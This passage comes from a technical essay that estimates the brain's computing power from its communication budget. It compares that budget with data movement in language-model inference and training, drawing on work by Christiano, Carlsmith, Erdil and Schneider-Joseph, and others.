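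Christiano thinks splitting the budget evenly between the two inputs is reasonable for many other production functions too. Half the budget will probably buy at least half the benefit that an input can provide. Moving half of that money to the other input would increase the other input by only 50%. He notes that current supercomputers use comparable amounts of energy on communication and computation, if we count communication within chips.

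If the brain also splits its budget evenly, its computation follows from its communication and the relative prices:

computation = communication × (cost per unit of communication ÷ cost per unit of computation)

The missing number is the energy the brain uses per operation. Christiano would bet that the brain needs at least 10 molecules of ATP to do the equivalent of one floating-point operation. Carlsmith estimates that the brain uses at most about 10^20 of these molecules per second. On these figures, if the brain used half of them for computation, it could do at most the equivalent of 5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, though the true figure could be thousands of times lower.

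Energy budgets for the cortex don't show whether the split between communication and computation is even. The ratio of energy for communication to energy for computation runs from 0.7 to about 40, depending on what counts as communication. A ratio of 40 would fit the simple formula only if communication contributed 40 times as much to performance as computation, or if evolution had missed a large improvement.

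Even without exact figures for the resources that computation and communication require, a production function could count against extreme estimates. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who thinks the brain performs the equivalent of 10^20 FLOP/s but has only the communication that Christiano estimated. Such a brain would apparently have done better to move some of its energy and volume from computation to communication. The objection is weaker if biological computation uses so little energy and volume that there was little to move.

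Christiano also considers that possibility. If extra computation adds less and less while communication stays fixed, a machine with more communication than the brain could match its overall performance with less computation. Under the simple formula, ten times the communication makes up for having a tenth of the computation. If the brain performed 10^20 FLOP/s, a machine with 900 times its long-distance communication, which is the H100's advantage in the table, could match it with about 10^17 FLOP/s. Using the H100's 34-fold advantage at short range instead, the machine would need 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

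That calculation assumes that communication and computation can replace each other. For a fixed program on a fixed machine they usually can't, as the roofline model shows. Designers can trade one for the other only when they can change the program or the structure of the network.

### Replacing communication with computation in artificial networks

Experiments with artificial neural networks test that trade-off on a small scale. An ordinary artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function and sends one number to the next layer. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* describes networks in which each neuron has several branches, loosely modelled on dendrites. Each branch has its own weights and applies its own nonlinear function. The neuron sends out only the sum of the branches' results, so it does more calculation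 for each number it transmits.

To compare the two designs fairly, the researchers kept the total amount of calculation the same. An ordinary layer with 8 inputs and 8 neurons has 64 weights. A layer with 4 inputs and 4 neurons, each with 4 branches, also has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 weights, but it transmits 4 numbers instead of 8. In general, giving each neuron K branches divides the number of neurons by the square root of K.

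The main test used ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. With the same amount of computation, the branched networks were about as accurate as the original if they had at least a quarter as many neurons. This was still true after the researchers removed 85% of the weights. In a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, branched neurons cut peak traffic within one kind of block by two-thirds, while accuracy fell from 80.9% to 80.6%.

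The speech-recognition results are the most useful because the researchers varied communication and computation separately. *Mitigating Communication Costs* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives the error rates below. Communication is the number of values passed between layers, and both communication and computation are shown relative to the baseline network.

| Communication | Computation | Branches per neuron | Test error |
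|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/16 | 1 | 15.39 |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 4 | 10.49 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 16 | 8.23 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 7.92 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 7.72 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 16 | 6.89 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 6.69 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 6.69 |

Communication is the same in the first three rows. The first fourfold increase in computation reduces the error by 4.9 points, and the second reduces it by only 2.3. This fits Christiano's assumption of diminishing returns, but three results on one task are weak evidence, and errors tend to fall more slowly as they approach zero anyway.

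The other rows show how little extra computation is needed to make up for reduced communication. Halving communication at the baseline level of computation raises the error from 7.72 to 7.92. Interpolation between the two networks with half the baseline's communication suggests that about 30% more computation would bring the error back to 7.72. At four times the baseline's computation, halving communication from twice the baseline to the baseline level doesn't change the error.

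Both results weaken the second premise of the communication method. The first three networks have identical communication between layers, yet their computation differs by a factor of 16 and their error rates by nearly a factor of two. An observer who knew only how much the layers communicate could infer little about either. Real dendrites also transform signals before the neuron sends a spike, so spike counts could similarly miss a lot of the brain's computation.

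The trade is attractive for engineers because moving data uses so much energy. Wu and colleagues cite 20 femtojoules to add two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules to fetch them from memory, about 64,000 times as much. They also measured memory traffic on an Nvidia A40. For layers too big for the chip's nearby memory, traffic fell roughly as expected, by half with 4 branches per neuron. Small layers saved less, and with 64 branches they sometimes ran more slowly than ordinary ones, probably because the extra nonlinear functions had to run on slower circuits.

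These networks pass continuous values between layers instead of spikes, and the researchers acknowledge that this limits comparisons with the brain. They also didn't estimate the resources a real dendrite needs to gather its inputs. The experiments show that the trade is possible in artificial networks, but the rate of exchange could be very different in the brain.

### One balance for brains and machines

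Carlsmith lists three objections that apply to every version of the method, and puts little weight on the resulting estimates. One objection is that the best balance between communication and computation depends on the task. For example, the gap between two supercomputers can vary with the benchmark. Linpack solves a dense system of equations and depends mainly on arithmetic speed, while HPCG works on sparse data and depends much more on memory. In figures from TOP500 (2026), Fugaku has 24% of the Linpack speed of El Capitan, an American supercomputer, but 92% of its HPCG speed.

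The brain uses the same hardware for many tasks, so its balance between communication and computing power is presumably a compromise among them. An AI that only wrote software or proved theorems might need a different balance. This objection is strongest against the ratio method, which relies on breadth-first search, a single task that needs almost no arithmetic.

The ratio of computation to communication in computers also changes over time. In Christiano's account, traditional processors performed less computation per unit of communication than GPUs, partly because software is easier to write when a program can use anything in memory, wherever it is stored. At the 5 to 10 operations per byte of a conventional machine, Christiano's estimate of 10^11 bytes per second for the brain would imply at most 10^12 FLOP/s, which is very low. The V100's ratio gives 10^13 and the H100's gives 3 × 10^13.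 One could argue for using the newest chips' ratios because engineers have had more practice, but those ratios also reflect what AI companies currently want to buy, and nothing suggests that the trend toward more computation per byte will stop at the brain's ratio.

The objection about constraints is the hardest to answer, because the second premise assumes that evolution and engineers face similar trade-offs. The brain uses each weight where it is stored, so it could do the same calculation as a GPU with far less traffic. The ratios of ordinary chips would then underestimate the brain's computation. But manufacturers can add fast multipliers to a chip at little cost, even if a given program leaves them idle, whereas a brain has to supply its cells with energy continuously. Chips may therefore have much more spare arithmetic capacity than a brain could sustain, in which case their ratios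 would overestimate the brain's computation. Without a way to measure operations in the brain, nobody can tell which error is larger.

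## How much data AI models move

Engineers can calculate how much data a language model moves, because they decide where to store its numbers and when the processor reads them. Moving this data often limits a model's speed more than arithmetic does. Language models also move data in a very different pattern from the brain, so they provide some evidence on whether an AI with human abilities would have to move as much information as a brain does.

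### Reading the weights for every token

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they are roughly analogous to the strengths of synapses. To produce a token, the processor reads the weights from memory and uses them in calculations on the text so far. Each token depends on the one before it, so the processor has to read the weights again for the next token. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) puts the arithmetic at about two operations per byte of weights, less than 1% of the 295 needed to fully use an H100 chip's capacity for arithmetic.

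Many recent models use only some of their weights, called the active weights, for each token. These "mixture of experts" models contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and use a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts, according to Ma and Patterson.

Suppose a model has 10^11 bytes of active weights and reads them at an H100's full memory bandwidth:

3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second ÷ 10^11 bytes per token ≈ 33 tokens per second

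This is an upper limit for one user. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports tests of models with 7 to 8 billion weights, each serving one user. An L4, a cheaper Nvidia chip, reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth, but an H100 reached only 27%. At 27%, the example model would produce 9 tokens per second, although a larger model might use a larger share of the bandwidth than the small ones tested.

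The example also needs more than one chip, because an H100 has only 80 billion bytes of memory. Eight H100s could read the weights in 3.7 milliseconds, but they would have to combine their partial results many times for each token. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, estimate that one such exchange among eight closely linked chips takes about 10 microseconds. If each token needed 200 exchanges, they would add 2 milliseconds and lower the limit from 268 to about 175 tokens per second.

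A technique called speculative decoding can produce more tokens each time the large model's weights are read from memory. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. *Inference Economics of Language Models*, from the research group Epoch AI, says this can double a large model's speed without raising costs or reducing quality.

An AI model moves much less data per operation when reading a user's prompt than when writing the reply, because all the prompt's tokens are available at the start and the processor can apply each weight to many of them at once. In the Qwen3 model, writing moves about 100 times as many bytes per operation as reading, according to *FengHuang* (2025).

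### Sharing each read among many users

A company that serves many users can apply the same principle. The processor reads each weight once and uses it to produce the next token for every user in the batch. The table shows the limits for the example model, assuming 1-byte weights, two operations per weight, and the bandwidth and peak arithmetic rate of one H100. The limits ignore the chip's memory capacity.

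| Users | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second | Share of peak arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 33 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 33 | 335 | 7% |
| 100 | 33 | 3,350 | 68% |
| 148 | 33 | 4,950 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 4,950 | 100% |

Up to about 148 users, each extra user costs almost nothing. Beyond that, arithmetic becomes the limit and everyone's speed falls.

Real systems gain less than this because some of the data is specific to each user. A model stores a record of each conversation, called the key-value cache, and reads it to produce every new token. As *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* explains, bandwidth limits this step however many users there are, because each has a separate cache. If each cache took 10^9 bytes, 100 users' caches would be as large as the weights, and everyone's speed would halve. Caches grow as conversations get longer. In a set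 of coding and office tasks that NVIDIA (2026) describes, the median length of the text the model had to process rose from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th.

Mixture-of-experts models also spread each read of an expert's weights over fewer tokens, because different tokens use different experts. If each token uses one expert in 64, a batch of 640 tokens gives each expert only ten tokens on average.

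Even so, sharing works well on the newest hardware. Running the Kimi K3 model on those tasks, 32 of NVIDIA's Rubin processors handled 1,024 queries at once, at about 50 tokens per second per query. A system with 48 processors of the previous generation handled only 48 queries at a similar speed.

### Traffic between chips during training

In training, a model processes a large batch of text, calculates how each weight should change to improve its predictions, and updates the weights. It repeats this step many thousands of times. The work is far too much for one chip, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe four ways to divide it:

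| Method | How the chips divide the work | What they send each other |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Each group of chips has a copy of the model and processes different text | Proposed changes to all the weights, once per step |
| Tensor parallelism | Chips share the weights of a single layer | Partial results, in every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | Chips hold different layers | The values for each token, as it moves to the next group of layers |
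| Expert parallelism | Chips hold different experts | The values for each token, on the way to its expert |

In data parallelism, every copy of the model must have the same weights after each training step, so each copy receives about two numbers per weight per step. For a model with 10^11 weights and 2-byte numbers, each copy receives about 4 × 10^11 bytes. If engineers double the number of copies but keep the same batch, each copy does half as much arithmetic but receives just as much data. With enough copies, the chips spend more time exchanging data than calculating.

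A larger batch gives each copy more arithmetic to do per step. But beyond a point called the critical batch size, the extra text improves each update very little.

### How large a training run can get

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated how large a three-month training run could be before data movement slowed it down. For clusters of H100s, they found that efficiency starts to fall at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in total. Clusters of the older A100 could reach 3 × 10^28. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains that the H100's bandwidth improved less than its arithmetic speed, so data movement limits it at a smaller training size.

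They also calculated a limit that no number of chips can overcome. It comes from latency, the minimum delay for each operation and message:

1. The model has 100 blocks of layers. Each step involves four multiplications of large matrices per block, and these have to happen in sequence. At 9 microseconds each, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
2. Three months therefore allow at most about 2.2 billion steps.
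3. With 4 million tokens per step, the model trains on 8.6 × 10^15 tokens.
4. A common rule of thumb calls for 20 training tokens per weight, which gives 4.3 × 10^14 weights.
5. Training takes about 6 operations per weight per token, for a total of about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

Doubling the batch size would quadruple the limit. In their main estimates, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size grows slowly, as the one-sixth power of training computation. If it grows as the one-third power, as the Chinese company DeepSeek reported, training would stay efficient up to about 3 × 10^33 FLOP, though they considered that rather optimistic.

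*Power Lines* (2025) later found that the critical batch size grows as a power of the number of training tokens, and *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) found that it hardly changes with the size of the model. Under the rule of 20 tokens per weight, the number of tokens grows as the square root of computation. The cautious assumption therefore means that the batch grows as the cube root of the number of tokens, and DeepSeek's result means that it grows as roughly the two-thirds power. The two assumptions give limits that differ by a factor of more than 100,000, so the 2024 figures are best read as a warning about one way of scaling up. *Throughput Optimization as a Strategic Lever in Large-Scale AI Systems* (2026) still cites both of these figures, 2 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^31.

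Better hardware would also raise the efficient limit. In the 2024 model, connecting every H100 at the speed of the links inside an eight-chip machine raises the limit to 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Cutting all delays to a tenth raises it to only 10^29 FLOP, but making both changes raises it to 5 × 10^31 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and that the largest runs grow about fivefold a year. A run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would be 40 times as large, which is a little over two years of growth at that rate.

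Engineers already have trouble with communication in much smaller runs. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes a "communication wall" in training Apertus, a model with 70 billion weights. The chips sent many small messages, each with a fixed delay, and the delays added up even when there was enough bandwidth. After improving the software, the team reached about 80% efficiency on 4,096 chips. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's new communication software for clusters of more than 100,000 chips, where older methods were too slow.

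Faster links speed up training, up to a point. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) modelled the training of GPT-3, a 175-billion-weight model, on up to about 8,000 chips. With links of 100 billion bits per second, performance was up to 9.7 times below the ideal. Links eight times as fast improved performance by up to 4.2 times. In simulations of a smaller model, *Scalable Synthesis of distributed LLM workloads through Symbolic Tensor Graphs* (2025) found that extra bandwidth helps less once there is enough.

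A model's design also affects how much bandwidth it needs. *Agora* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-weight model on computers connected by the internet, each holding some of the layers. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the data that passes between computers but quadruples the arithmetic, so the wider model needs half as much bandwidth per operation. In the live run, training speed depended on delays and the type of processor, and bandwidth above a minimum level made no difference.

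### Energy and hardware trends

Fetching numbers from memory also takes much more energy than adding them. By Ma and Patterson's figures, one stack of the newest type of fast memory on AI chips uses 40 watts to deliver 1.638 × 10^12 bytes per second, or about 24 picojoules per byte. Fetching two 32-bit numbers from this memory therefore takes about 10,000 times as much energy as adding them, which is less than the factor of 64,000 that Wu and colleagues cite.

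The brain uses each weight at the synapse that stores it, so it avoids the energy of fetching weights from memory. In Lennie's energy budget, a spike uses about 1.2 × 10^-14 joules for each synapse it reaches. Fetching a 1-byte weight from the newest memory takes about 2,000 times as much. Dividing all of the cortex's energy among its synaptic events lowers the ratio to about 260. When 100 users share one read of a weight, the energy per use falls to a hundredth, which makes up for much of the difference.

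Memory bandwidth has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed for years, but bandwidth between machines has improved more unevenly. The table compares Nvidia's eight-chip machines, using figures from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph.

| Change | Arithmetic | Memory bandwidth | Network bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 to A100 | × 2.5 | × 1.7 | × 4 |
| A100 to H100 | × 3.2 | × 2.2 | × 2 |
| V100 to H100 | × 7.9 | × 3.7 | × 8 |

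Manufacturers have since put more effort into memory. Ma and Patterson list eight memory stacks on Nvidia's 2026 Rubin chip, each moving up to 2.05 × 10^12 bytes per second. The H100 has five stacks of an older type, each moving up to 0.82 × 10^12, so the total bandwidth per chip has quadrupled. The price per unit of bandwidth rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this type of memory now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024.

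The AI chips shipped since 2022 can read a total of about 7 × 10^19 bytes per second from memory, and Epoch AI finds that this total has grown about fourfold a year. If each synaptic event counts as one byte, this bandwidth equals the synaptic traffic of 110,000 to 3.9 million human brains. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. The index behind the 4.6-fold figure accounts for memory and communication between chips, so a forecast based on FLOP/s alone would have missed much of the growth.

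Engineers could also move less data by putting processors closer to memory, as in the brain. Ma and Patterson estimate that putting processors inside the memory chips would give 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt, and putting them on separate chips nearby would give 2 to 5 times. They prefer the second design for data centres. The first would require programmers to divide a model into pieces of 32 to 64 million bytes that rarely interact, which is hard with a language model.

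### Whether an AI has to match the brain's traffic

The example model, with about 10^11 weights, could have 100 blocks that each pass on 12,288 values for each token, the width of GPT-3. At 2 bytes per value and 33 tokens per second, the blocks send each other about 8 × 10^7 bytes per second. The table compares this with the earlier estimates for the brain in the same units.

| Bytes per second | Brain | Example model, one user |
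|---|---|---|
| Signals between parts, counted once | 10^9 across the brain, 10^11 from all neurons | 8 × 10^7 |
| Weights used, at 1 byte each | 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 | 3.3 × 10^12 |

The model's signals amount to between a twelfth and about a thousandth of the brain's. Counting the wider layers inside each block would raise the model's figure about fivefold, to less than half of the brain's long-distance traffic. The model also uses 5 to 190 times fewer weights per second than the brain, but it has to move each one from memory to a processor.

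The argument that an AI must move as much data as the brain assumes that communication limits large systems of any design. Experience with training clusters supports this. When a job is spread over more chips, each chip does less arithmetic per byte it receives, and teams at Meta and elsewhere have had to rewrite their software as a result. Christiano suspects that evolution found a nearly optimal design for at least some tasks. If so, and if human abilities require a large system, the brain's traffic would be close to the minimum for those tasks.

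This argument explains why communication is a constraint, but not why an AI should need about as much of it as the brain does. The amount depends heavily on design, as the wider layers in *Agora* and the branched artificial neurons of Wu and colleagues show. The argument is also hard to reconcile with what existing models can do.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in March that AI had solved an open research problem in mathematics, and AI systems have since proved much better-known conjectures. They also complete software projects that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. If the example model is roughly the right size, these systems do such work with far less internal signalling than a brain. The leading companies keep their models' sizes secret, but even a model with ten times as many active weights as the example would use them at a rate near the bottom of the brain's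 range. This is strong evidence that some expert work doesn't require as much internal signalling as the brain uses.

When many copies of a model solve a problem together, their success is weaker evidence that the problem can be solved with less communication than a brain uses. Twelve copies of the example model send as many signals between their blocks as Christiano estimates travel across the brain, and about 1,200 copies match the output of all the brain's neurons. A result that took thousands of agents may therefore have required at least as much communication as a brain uses.

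Training complicates the comparison further. H100s running at full speed would take about 5 × 10^11 chip-seconds to complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and in that time they could read up to 1.7 × 10^24 bytes from memory. At one byte per synaptic event, a brain handles between 1.7 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 bytes in 30 years. That traffic covers both learning and working, whereas a model may need little traffic in use partly because it moved so much data during training.

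Current models are also still worse than skilled people at some tasks, including much physical work and parts of open-ended research, such as judging which findings matter. Too little internal communication could be one reason. A robot has to process sensor data continuously and respond in time, so it can't wait to share each read of the weights with a hundred other users. But the cause could equally be a lack of suitable training data or a poor training method, and more bandwidth would then make the models faster but not more capable.
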